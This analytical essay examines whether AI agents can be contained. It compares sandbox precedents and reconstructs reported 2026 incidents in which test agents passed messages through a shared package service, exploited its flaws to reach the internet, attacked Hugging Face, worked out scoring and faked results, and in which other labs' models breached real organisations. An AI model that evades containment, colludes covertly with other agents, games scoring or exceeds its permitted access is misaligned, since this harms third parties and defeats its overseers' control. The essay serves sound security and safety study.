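| libkrun | Small virtual machine | 0 | 0 |

Eleven flaws in two years is not many. The Linux kernel had about 3,500 in the same period, although many of those would be out of reach from inside a sandbox. Containers are the most exposed to kernel flaws, which is why iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, written by a container specialist, says that "containers don't contain".

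Low counts can mislead. Andronchik and Lokhmakov think libkrun's count is zero most likely because few people have looked, so they leave it out of their ranking. They also present two Firecracker flaws from 2026 as the engine's first escapes, though they list an older potential one from before 2021. Neither 2026 flaw came with a published attack that took full control of the host. Cloud Hypervisor's first possible escape also appeared in 2026. Three flaws are too few to establish a trend, but they show that an engine's clean record can end quickly.

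The study's findings on repairs favour the execution reading. For coordinated disclosures, where researchers tell the developers privately and wait, the engines' developers published fixes on the same day as the flaws. The study cautions that this is an artefact of the data, because developers announce these flaws only once the fix is ready. Products varied in how quickly they adopted new engine versions, with delays ranging from zero to more than 471 days, and customers of one hosted service had no way to find out how long theirs was. Another default installation used an engine version that nobody had updated for 399 days.

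Delays of that length greatly increase exposure. Suppose researchers publish escapes from an engine at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and an operator installs each fix L years after publication. The operator is then exposed to at least one publicly known escape for a fraction 1 − e^(−λL) of the time. If the average is one escape a year, an operator who installs fixes a week late is exposed about 2% of the time, while one who uses the same engine but installs fixes 399 days late is exposed about two thirds of the time. The formula leaves out zero-days, which threaten both operators equally.

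Product settings also mattered. The container product gave its containers elevated privileges in a way that switched off several Linux protections, all of which the underlying engine supported. Operators could not restore them without editing the product's source code. Code inside that product could also read ten details identifying the host, including its disks' serial numbers, while two of the small virtual machines revealed none.

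Either side could quote the security writer Bruce Schneier. In September he introduced the Trail of Bits engineer's account by saying flatly that using a virtual machine to contain an agent won't work. Guido's own firm supplied some of the best evidence against off-the-shelf virtual machines. But one reader of Schneier's blog quotes a further passage, apparently from the same account, about a test against Firecracker. The agent froze the machine but did not escape, though the engineer thought it might have with more time. The passage also recommends least privilege, logging, active monitoring, time limits and a fresh environment for each use. Those are standard measures, so the experiment counts more against a popular type of product than against security as a discipline.

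A month earlier, Schneier, in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, had called the July breach a major security failure that OpenAI turned into a publicity opportunity. He also called "all attempts at control" futile, but the attempts he lists are limits on who may use a model, export controls, blocked queries, kill switches and research pauses, not sandboxes. He thinks they will fail because comparable models are becoming freely available. He also argues that human language always leaves goals underspecified, so models will keep meeting them in unexpected ways. This is a reason to want limits that don't depend on the model's understanding. In the two posts, he sides with the critics of OpenAI's security and against ordinary virtual machines, but he doesn't say whether careful engineering would be enough.

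### Browsers

A web browser runs code from every site its user visits, and some of those sites are hostile. Google's Chrome has used a sandbox since its release in 2008. The part that handles a web page cannot open files or contact the network directly. It has to send each request to a more privileged part of the browser, which checks it. The arrangement resembles an agent and its package server, except that Google designed the interface for hostile code and pays outsiders to attack it.

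The attackers include criminals, spyware companies and governments, and some succeed every year. In 2025 Google fixed eight Chrome flaws that attackers were already using, though not all of them were ways out of the sandbox. An attacker usually needs at least two flaws, one to take over the part of the browser that handles the page and another to escape the sandbox. In March 2025 the security company Kaspersky reported a campaign against Russian media and universities in which opening a link was enough to infect a computer. The designers had made a wrong assumption about how the sandbox and Windows would interact. Google released a fix within days.

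That speed is the main reason browsers are as safe as they are. Chrome has received weekly security updates since 2023, and it installs them on billions of devices with little effort from users. After Spectre broke a deeper assumption, Google changed Chrome's design to give each website its own process, which uses roughly 10% more memory. Horatau concludes more generally that browser engineers expect attackers to defeat the sandbox eventually, so they add further controls and monitoring to limit the damage.

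An AI developer can copy browser makers' design and weekly updates, but it is less clear that it can tolerate failure as they do. Browser makers usually learn about a new escape because somebody has used it, and the early victims bear the loss. That is accepted when the loss is a few hundred infected computers. If an escaped agent could break into other companies, a developer might not want to wait for the first escape to learn of a flaw. Attackers also have to use their escapes sparingly, since each use risks exposing the flaw, and an agent in the middle of a task is unlikely to show the same restraint.

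### Malware laboratories

Malware analysts know that the program in the sandbox may be hostile. A typical analyst runs it on a virtual machine or a spare computer for a few minutes, records what it does, then restores the machine to a clean state. Many laboratories replace the internet with a simulation that answers the program's requests, so they can observe its behaviour without letting it reach outside computers.

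Nobody publishes a count of escapes from such laboratories, and the known cases are few. Much more often, containment fails because malware detects the sandbox and behaves harmlessly until it is somewhere else. The best-documented flaws are in the analysis tools. In December 2015, researchers at Google's Project Zero showed that a single email could take over an appliance that the security company FireEye sold for inspecting suspicious files, because the appliance could be made to run code from a file it was only supposed to examine. FireEye released a temporary fix within hours and a complete one within two days.

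This is probably the closest of the four precedents for tests of dangerous abilities. The July testers wanted hostile behaviour and needed only a score from the sandbox. A laboratory-style version of the test would have used a fixed set of packages and a simulated network. The precedent is weaker for agents that do useful work, because their output has to leave the sandbox.

Malware samples are also much simpler than agents. Most are finished programs that, once cut off from their authors, cannot rewrite themselves when the first attempt fails. An agent can revise its approach many times in one run. Olson makes this point by comparing the contained model to a prisoner who specialises in picking locks. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, rejects talk of "rogue" AI as firmly as any of OpenAI's critics. But Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented'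 Autonomous Cyber Attack* also quotes her saying that very few people understand the existing limitations of sandboxing. Her example shows that a person can accept much of premise 3 while doubting premise 2.

### Air gaps and Stuxnet

Governments use air gaps to protect weapons, intelligence and nuclear plants, so air gaps attract the most capable attackers. The standard example of an air gap failing is Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010. It had reached computers with no internet connection that controlled uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. People still carried files into the plant on removable drives, although Iran's engineers had assumed that being offline put it out of reach. Stuxnet made centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings. Iran replaced roughly 1,000 centrifuges around that time, according to outside estimates. Journalists and researchers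 widely attribute the operation to the United States and Israel, but neither has officially confirmed it.

Stuxnet was unusual, but other malware has also crossed air gaps. In 2008 an infected drive carried malware into classified American military networks, and the Pentagon took about 14 months to remove it. In 2021 the security company ESET reviewed 15 years of such operations and found 17 sets of tools designed to cross air gaps, all of which relied on USB drives. Academics have shown that computers can also leak data through sound, heat or radio signals, but ESET found no case of attackers using those methods.

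Defenders of air gaps reply that rare breaches do not make a method useless. Stuxnet used four zero-days and detailed knowledge of one plant's equipment, and it probably took years to prepare. An air gap that forces attackers to do that much work will keep out nearly everyone. This reply is sound, but it shows only that air gaps greatly reduce the number of successful attacks. That is enough to support premise 2 if "reliably" means rarely failing, but Stuxnet shows that the premise is false if "reliably" means never failing against a very capable attacker.

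Software flaws take longer to repair behind an air gap than on connected systems. Microsoft took until December 2010 to fix the last of the four Windows flaws, and an isolated plant would then have had to carry the updates in by hand, by the same route the attackers had used. Operators often delay such updates because they think isolation makes them less urgent.

Stuxnet also differs from the AI case because its makers were outside and wanted to get in, whereas an agent starts inside and what matters is what gets out. An isolated agent has no outside engineers supplying it with zero-days and plans of the building. It has to work with what it finds behind the air gap, which favours the defender. However, somebody will regularly carry the agent's output across the gap, and limiting what may cross is hard even for a program's own makers. Stuxnet's makers restricted each infected drive to three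 new machines, apparently to keep the program near its target, but by September 2010 it had spread to about 100,000 computers around the world.

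## What the failures of 2026 showed

OpenAI's agents began leaving one another messages in the company's package service in May 2026, two months before some of them broke into Hugging Face. The fullest accounts of those months are a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published on August 26. METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. According to both accounts, OpenAI wrongly assumed that its test runs were separate from one another, that the package service was safe, and that an alert would lead somebody to stop a dangerous run.

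### Runs assumed to be separate

ExploitGym, the test behind the July breach, gives each agent a program with a specified flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string called the flag. From July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, each in its own sandbox and supposed to work alone. But the sandboxes shared one package service, a product called Artifactory that OpenAI ran on its own computers.

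Agents had already used the package service to communicate during training. On May 8 an agent was working on a spreadsheet exercise that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on internet files the agent couldn't reach. The agent tried and failed to get out through the package service, leaving a file there in the process. On May 12 another agent, which lacked a protein database file, deliberately left a note in the service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own. The agents didn't need to exploit a flaw to do this, because the shared credential OpenAI had given them for installing packages also let them store files.

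Saltzer and Schroeder warned against this kind of sharing in 1975 with their principle of least common mechanism, so the first message board supports the view that OpenAI neglected standard practice. In early July OpenAI removed the shared credential and rebuilt the service, which erased the messages. But by July 8 agents had found another way to leave messages, which according to METR required only the permissions needed to install packages. The service was not designed to hide one user's activity from another, so it offered what Lampson called a storage channel. Tighter permissions alone would not have closed this channel, but OpenAI could have closed it by giving each run its own copy of the service or a fixed set of packages.

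Between July 8 and July 13, roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

Tasks that the agents could not solve drove much of this activity. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one, since (0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47. Some of the tasks are probably impossible. ExploitGym estimates that in 30 to 40% of cases the specified flaw gives no way to reach the flag. OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up, and that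 agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the message board.

The earliest escape attempt OpenAI describes happened during the spreadsheet exercise, which had nothing to do with hacking. The mapping company's agent could be in the same position if its package server lacked a file the job required. A threat model that covers only an agent's mistakes would leave out such an attempt.

### A package service assumed to be safe

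OpenAI assumed that agents could use the package service's internet connection only to fetch packages. On May 26, agents exploited a flaw that made the service contact other addresses for them, which turned it into a confused deputy. On June 26, agents used a different, previously unknown flaw to become administrators of the service. Nobody had planted these flaws, unlike the weaknesses in SandboxEscapeBench, a test that researchers published in March. In that test, leading models had escaped from containers through weaknesses such as excessive privileges, but had failed in the hardest scenarios.

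The agents used the service so heavily that it crashed on July 4. The next day, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator privileges. They blocked the routes they knew about and had a rebuilt service running on July 6. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. A few minutes after midnight UTC on July 8, at most about a day after the tests resumed, agents were back on the internet after exploiting another flaw in the same product.

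Willison (2026) reports in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that the release notes for a later version of Artifactory list eight flaws, apparently credited to OpenAI. OpenAI's staff may have found some of these while investigating, so the agents may not have used all eight. Still, the flaws suggest that Artifactory was a poor choice of boundary.

On July 9 an agent gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox, and a second agent independently did the same that night. When the second agent then tried to connect to the internet, OpenAI's network controls refused the connection, so it got out through the package service instead. Taking over the virtual machine was not enough to reach the internet, nor was it necessary, because other agents were already online. The simple rule that refused connections worked, but the complicated service that provided an exception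 to it failed repeatedly. OpenAI's report describes no case of an agent breaking out of a virtual machine into the physical computer beneath it, so hypervisors kept their good record in July.

Once online, the agents moved through other companies' systems. They gained full control inside the Modal customer's container. Modal says its isolation kept them there, and OpenAI's findings support this. But the container could connect to the rest of the internet, so confining the agents to it did not protect Hugging Face.

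On July 10 an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. Hugging Face's servers process datasets that users upload, and the company had assumed this was safe. FireEye had made much the same assumption about suspicious files in 2015. On July 11 agents used previously unknown flaws in this processing to read confidential data and then run their own commands. Less than 13 hours after first running commands on one server, they had administrator-level access across several groups of Hugging Face's computers. They also copied four private collections of source code. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, which recovered about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13.

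Hugging Face locked the agents out on July 13, but the attack had already weakened. Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at once. METR does not know why, though it suspects an outside process stopped them. Nobody knows how much further the attack would have gone if they had kept running.

Attacking Hugging Face could not have raised the agents' scores. Within hours of setting up the main message board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. From reading the ExploitGym paper, they expected a check on how they had obtained the flag, but OpenAI's version of the test had none. METR concludes that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on a search for solutions, though its shorter summary also describes the concern with scoring. On either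 account, an engineer who had asked what the agents stood to gain would have concluded that they had no reason to attack.

### Alerts assumed to lead to a stop

OpenAI had several warnings before Hugging Face noticed anything. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also found instances of forbidden internet access. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff said there was no need to stop the run. The July 5 investigation found a much more serious break-in, but the investigation's leaders did not know how much the agents were communicating, and the tests restarted two days later.

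OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, and on July 17 OpenAI got in touch as a customer worried about its own data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, lists OpenAI's failure to notice the attack for a week among the main findings. The attack could evidently be detected, because Hugging Face, a much smaller company, spotted the intruders within days and says it did so largely with its own AI tools. OpenAI was better placed to detect the attack because it had the agents' written reasoning, which Hugging Face lacked.

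On July 19 an alert finally led responders to stop the ExploitGym runs. The monitoring tool raised the alert at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin shutting the runs down until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself, and took over a machine that ran the package service. They took over the machine through a Linux kernel flaw that was already public, which makes this the clearest example in the affair of an ordinary maintenance lapse. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on July 20 and announced it on July 21.

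A delay of a few hours is normal when a company responds to human intruders, but these agents needed less than 13 hours to go from one of Hugging Face's servers to controlling several groups of servers. For an alert to be useful, responders have to decide what to do much faster than that. OpenAI has since given its responders 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm in the most severe cases.

### Carelessness or capability

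Much of this record supports the view that OpenAI failed to do what security engineers already knew how to do. It let thousands of runs share a service and a credential, did not fix a publicly known flaw, and allowed a suspicious run to continue. It had also switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. OpenAI later found that running its models with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.

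That is a large reduction, but it is less reassuring given the scale of the test. Applied evenly to the 700 attackers, it would have left about seven, and according to METR, a single agent found both the Hugging Face credentials and the first way into the company's servers. The measures also work mainly by making the model less inclined to misbehave, so their success is evidence more about alignment than about containment.

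OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company had such monitors in July, but they did not run on these tests. The claim is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But it concerns the system running in August, after OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at catching this type of behaviour. The July monitors might have done worse. An alarm is also only useful if somebody acts on it, and a conventional tool had raised one two weeks before the breach.

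The evidence that containment has become harder mostly concerns unknown flaws. OpenAI says that it had tested and validated the sandbox, and that agents got around it by combining several previously unknown flaws in the package service. After responders repaired the service, agents broke through again within about a day of the tests resuming. Because repairing the flaws OpenAI knew about made little difference, carelessness about known flaws does not fully explain the failure.

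These facts count more heavily against repairing a complex service each time an agent breaks it than against containment in general. Such repairs did not work in July and seem unlikely to work with more capable agents. Refusing network connections worked at the one point where an agent is known to have tested that rule directly. An engineer from 1975 would have recommended refusing connections, but OpenAI's researchers needed the service to give their agents software. The breach therefore does not discredit the method for strict isolation, but it does show how quickly a convenient exception can undo that isolation.

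Nobody outside OpenAI has checked most of the details this assessment depends on. METR had agreed with OpenAI not to examine how well the safeguards worked or how much of OpenAI's infrastructure the agents had compromised. It also did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI says CrowdStrike, a security company it brought in, validated key findings. Forlini points out that OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave the agents. But METR says the instructions clearly told each agent to use only the specified flaw.

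METR's findings have limits too. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where marked. METR also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some drafting decisions. Its researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, most far too long for a person to read, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. At least 7% of the transcripts contained results that agents had faked, apparently as small experiments. The figures of 1,200 and 700 agents are best treated as good estimates. Hugging Face's logs separately confirm that the break-in happened and when.

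### Open connections at Anthropic and the AI Security Institute

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into three real organisations, the earliest in April. An outside company, Irregular, had supplied the test environments. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the machines had internet access, although Claude's instructions said they did not.

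Four runs attacked the same organisation, whose web address matched the name of a fictional company in the exercise. They obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software in a public registry. The software was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to go further into the company's infrastructure. In the last incident, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before compromising one.

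The models got in with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and did not need an unknown flaw. They did not have to escape from anything because the connection was open. An engineer could probably have found the problem before the exercise by trying to open an outside web page from the test machines. Of the 2026 failures, this one most clearly supports the view that containment fails when people neglect what they know.

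The failures also suggest that even competent organisations do not yet contain advanced AI routinely. Anthropic and Irregular both specialise in testing dangerous abilities, but neither noticed the open connection until the July review. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of that month had not noticed the attacks either. The models' own judgement did not reliably stop the attacks. The internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but Claude Opus 4.7 carried on in all four of its runs after recognising a real system. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases.

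The next incident happened days after OpenAI's announcement. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access and disabled some of their safeguards to measure what they could do, as AISI's *Incident Report* explains. Agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations between July 25 and July 28, according to the institute's technical report, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Incident Report*. Out-Law adds that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do online.

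AISI ran the tests 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs (8%). As far as the institute knows, all of the attempts failed. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes the most serious sequence, in which an agent used potentially deceptive behaviour against the maintainer of a piece of software, who rejected the agent's code. General monitoring had detected unusual network traffic, and Cyber Daily reports that AISI began investigating within an hour of discovering the activity. This was a much better response than OpenAI's in June, although the unsanctioned behaviour had gone on for up to three days before AISI discovered it.

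The agents in AISI's case had permission to use the connection, so this was not an escape in the usual sense, but nothing limited what they could do with it. An air gap would have kept the agents away from real people and organisations, but it would also have made this test impossible.

The failures fall into the following types:

| Incident | Missing control | Misconfigured control | Control defeated by an unknown flaw | Failure to respond |
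|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training and tests, May to July 6 | Nothing kept users of the package service apart | Many runs shared one credential | Package service, June 26 | Observations in late May and the June 27 alert did not lead to a stop |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 8 to 13 | No monitoring of the agents' reasoning | Modal customer's application open to the internet | Package service again, and Hugging Face's data processing | Tests had restarted before anyone understood the earlier warnings |
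| OpenAI's own network, July 13 to 19 | No reliable barrier between the package service and other systems | Public kernel flaw unrepaired, and stolen keys left in readable storage | Package service, July 13 | Five and a half hours from alert to first shutdown |
| Anthropic's tests, April to July | No check of outside connections and no live monitoring | Internet access left on | None | No alert to respond to |
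| AISI's tests, July 25 to 28 | No limits on actions online | None reported | None reported | None reported |

Some of the entries are matters of judgement. The flaws in the package service could also count as a missing control, since OpenAI had no other barrier that would hold when the service failed. Someone who thinks containment is an ordinary engineering task would probably move them to that column. But the table shows that unknown flaws played a part only at OpenAI and its victim, and that every incident involved at least one failure that a competent engineer could have recognised in advance.

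### How many runs stayed contained

Calculating a failure rate requires knowing how many runs did not fail, and the disclosures give very little of that information. Anthropic gives the most. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found six that led to a breach, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer running 100,000 such tests a year would expect about four to lead to a breach. But Anthropic does not say how many of the reviewed runs had the faulty open connection. If only a few hundred did, the breach rate among those runs was far higher than one in 23,500.

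AISI's 8% measures misconduct among agents that already had internet access, so it is not directly comparable with Anthropic's figure. It also averages seven models that behaved very differently. Seventeen of the 19 actions came from runs of Mythos 5, so that model's rate must have been higher than most of the others'.

The calculation is not possible for OpenAI. METR says the company launched at least tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, but OpenAI withheld some quantitative details as commercially sensitive. The share of agents that joined the attack would be 3.5% if there were 20,000 agents and less than 1% if there were 90,000. Even an exact total would not give a rate of independent escapes, because most of the attackers followed routes that a few agents had found and shared.

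The known cases are also a biased sample, which could overstate or understate the problem. They come from tests that had powerful models attempt hacking with safeguards removed, so ordinary agents doing ordinary work should cause trouble less often. But Anthropic found its breaches only because it went looking after someone else's disclosure. A developer that has never searched its own records could have had similar incidents in April without knowing it.

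## How a capable AI differs from the threats that existing controls were built for

After investigating how its agents had broken into another company, OpenAI concluded in its technical report that groups of attacking agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", although they make an attacker considerably more capable. OpenAI thinks the established principles of least privilege, isolation and strong authentication matter as much as ever, and that companies need to apply them more strictly. This conclusion is mainly about defending a company against someone else's agents. A developer that confines its own agent is in a more unusual position, because it built the possible attacker and owns the computers the attacker runs on.

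People who consider containment a new problem point to six differences between a capable AI and earlier threats. A difference is old if existing controls already account for it, one of degree if the same controls work but must be stronger, and new only if earlier designers faced nothing comparable.

### A program that looks for its own way out

Most malware cannot adapt by itself, but people usually direct the more serious kinds. The program sends what it finds to its operators over the internet, and they work out what to try next and send new instructions. So defenders have dealt with intelligent attackers inside their networks for decades, and the Air Force panel of 1972 already assumed such an attacker.

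Cutting the network connection stops this kind of malware from adapting, because it separates the program from the people directing it. That doesn't work for the mapping company's agent, which needs its connection to the model to do anything. But unlike a bank facing a criminal gang, the company can record every command, read the model's written reasoning and stop the agent by closing that one connection.

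Ten years before the July breach, *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) described how seeking a higher score could lead an AI to break out of a test. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that matches people across most tasks.) The paper's example is an AI trained to play Super Mario. Human players had already found bugs that let them run their own code inside a Mario game, which is enough to set the score to the largest number the game can store, 2³¹ − 1, or about 2.1 billion. But the software that reports the score to the AI might accept larger numbers, so the AI could gain by breaking out of the game and into the computer that runs it. The AI wouldn't need to be hostile to do this, because it would treat a bug like any other feature of the game.

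The same paper calls malware containment the most similar problem that anyone had studied well, and says that its tools cover only part of what an AI container needs. A container should:

- block unintended channels, including any that last from one test to the next
- protect the records of what the AI did
- shut the AI down if it goes where it should not
- let researchers repeat a run exactly
- restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards
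- keep simultaneous tests from communicating.

An air gap helps with the first of these but does little for the rest. Malware laboratories also want several of them, but an AI developer depends on them more because it uses the test results to decide what the model is allowed to do next.

The number of attempts also differs. Steering malware takes skilled people, and there are only so many of them. Suppose a sandbox is good enough that a determined agent escapes in only one run out of 10,000. If a developer launches 30,000 independent runs, a plausible size for OpenAI's July tests, the chance of at least one escape is

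1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 ≈ 1 − e⁻³ ≈ 95%.

To bring that chance down to 5%, the developer would need a sandbox that fails in no more than about one run in 585,000. The developer would also struggle to show that the sandbox was this reliable. By the 3/N rule that applied to cloud providers, it would have to withstand about 1.8 million serious escape attempts without a failure.

An agent's search therefore differs from a human intruder's in degree. A control that stops a patient human intruder can also stop an agent, but it has to withstand far more attempts. OpenAI now advises companies to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction or proceeds one step at a time.

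### Abilities that nobody has measured yet

Designers of security controls rarely know who the attackers will be, so they assume the worst. A proof, such as the one for seL4, already covers the worst case because it applies to every program. Without a proof, designers rely on experience of what attackers have managed so far. That experience may be out of date for a new model, and the developer finds out what the model can do by running it. Babcock and colleagues write that the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe are "not necessarily safe themselves". They also thought the first AI with human-level ability might emerge unexpectedly from a project with narrower aims, so the researchers would be running it without suitable precautions.

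Malware analysts also run a program to find out what it does, but they can usually assume that it will resemble earlier malware. A better comparison may be a laboratory that receives an unidentified pathogen. The laboratory can start with strict precautions and relax them as it learns more. An AI developer could do the same by first testing each new model behind an air gap with very few tools, but these early tests would reveal little about what the model can do with better tools.

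An agent can also gain new capabilities during a long task. In *When the sandbox won't hold*, Ramesh (2026) reports that Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, thinks OpenAI was wrong to rely on an assessment of the model's intent made at the start of the test. Alabi thinks each new capability should prompt a reassessment of what the model can do, which tools it may use and whether the task should continue.

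The model's weights normally stay the same during a run, but the agent gains passwords, access and information, and in July it gained them quickly. Human intruders build up access in the same way, and security teams already watch for it, so Alabi's advice is a stricter form of existing practice.

It is harder to find a precedent for training between runs. OpenAI describes a training exercise in which an agent had to make a post on a simulated social media site show a particular time. The site had no setting for the time, so the agent explored its surroundings, gained full control of the computer and changed the time that way. In another exercise, the agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original and copied it. The automatic scoring counted both as successes, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. OpenAI later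 searched the records and found that this kind of probing had become more frequent during one training run for the research model behind most of the July attack.

OpenAI also trained that model during the weeks when agents could use the package service to exchange messages and reach the internet, so the flawed environment may have helped produce the agents that later got out of the repaired one. Malware authors learn from weak sandboxes too, but they do it deliberately and at their own expense. Uncertainty about an attacker's abilities is an old problem that differs here only in degree, but a sandbox whose flaws train the agent inside it to look for more flaws is a new one.

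### Copies that cooperate

Lampson's confinement problem already involved two cooperating parties, a service that leaks data and an owner who collects it. Later work on covert channels also assumed that the sender and receiver have agreed on a code and will use any channel they can find. A designer who makes that assumption doesn't need to predict whether two agents will cooperate. The remedy is to keep the agents apart, which is also the last requirement on Babcock and colleagues' list.

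Earlier programs colluded because somebody had written them to do so, but in 2026 OpenAI's agents began cooperating without anyone planning it. OpenAI had given them separate tasks, and one agent's note requesting a missing file started an exchange. By July the agents had worked out a protocol for sorting messages, addressing particular agents, sharing tools and resolving conflicts between their actions. OpenAI calls the result the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. Copies of one model probably cooperate more easily than unrelated programs do, since they are likely to look in the same places and understand each other's notes. But the agents did not have to be identical, since copies of another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also joined in.

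Estimating risk one run at a time leaves out cooperation between agents, which can matter a good deal. The 95% figure assumed independent runs. If one sandbox design in a hundred has a flaw, and one agent in a hundred would find it, the average escape rate is still 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. But if all 30,000 agents use the same design, the chance of any escape falls to about 1%, and about 300 agents get out when the design is flawed. The expected number of escapes is three, the same as with independent runs. If agents can tell each other about the flaw, the number that get out could approach 30,000.

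Shared designs and shared messages therefore make escapes rarer but much larger. A developer might see years of clean results followed by one very bad week, and the clean years would have been little evidence about the risk. The frequency and size of escapes change, but the threat is old. An engineer who had followed Lampson in 1973 would have isolated the runs from each other.

### Persuading the people who read the output

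An AI agent that cannot get past a technical control might ask a person to bypass it. Human attackers routinely do this, for example by phoning an employee, claiming to be from the IT department and asking for a password. Companies protect themselves with rules that work however convincing the caller is, such as a bank's rule that staff must confirm a large payment by calling a number already on file.

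The best-known attempt to test whether an AI could persuade someone to release it is a game that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played twice in 2002. One person plays an AI in a sealed computer, and the other plays the gatekeeper, who can let it out. They exchange text messages for at least two hours. Yudkowsky played the AI, and both gatekeepers, Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July, let him out, even though he would have had to pay them $10 and $20 respectively if they had kept him in.

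After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down rules for others. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, but may resist by any means, including flatly refusing to be convinced. Neither player may reveal what they said without the other's consent. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy because he thought people who read a transcript would say they would not have fallen for it.

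Secrecy also means that nobody can check why he won. The wiki article *AI-box experiment* criticises it as contrary to the methods of science, and Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The article quotes his later account of three more games, played after people had offered him thousands of dollars. He won the first and lost the next two, which left him with three wins in five, and he gave up because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. Other people have tried since. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, the pseudonymous Tuxedage claimed two victories and then rewrote the rules, which he thought had several defects. Another player described a defeat in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. The players volunteered and chose whether to publish, so these games don't give a success rate. At most they show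 that some people who were sure they could not be persuaded were wrong.

The game is a poor model of containment because it favours the AI in some ways and is too hard on it in others. It favours the AI because a single gatekeeper can release it and is not allowed to walk away. A company could require several approvals, and Yudkowsky suggested a version with a committee but did not try it. The game is too hard on the AI because it wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly sets it free. Getting the gatekeeper to accept a dangerous blueprint, or to allow a restricted internet connection for fetching information, does not count as a win. OpenAI's agents got out in July through something much like that restricted connection, and they did not have to persuade anyone to provide it.

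*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined a more modest proposal, an "oracle" AI that only answers questions. The paper found considerable difficulties even with this, because a powerful system might have flawed goals and people would still act on its answers. Bostrom later suggested building several slightly different oracles and showing people an answer only when all of them agree. This helps if the oracles would mislead people in different ways, but less if they share a flaw.

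How much an AI can say to people is also adjustable. Yampolskiy proposed restricting an AI to answering a few multiple-choice questions. Answers to ten questions with four options each carry at most 10 × log₂ 4 = 20 bits, which is not enough for an argument. In a 2016 paper, Babcock and colleagues thought this would work but would severely limit the AI's usefulness. The mapping agent, for example, could not deliver its program that way. They proposed adjusting the limit to the AI's intelligence. In their view, an untrusted AI above some level should not hold two-way conversations, and above a higher level, people should be careful even with its log files.

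Until recently there was little evidence on whether any AI was more persuasive than a skilled person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI that tried to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated. Participants were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI.

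| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of an online panel | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

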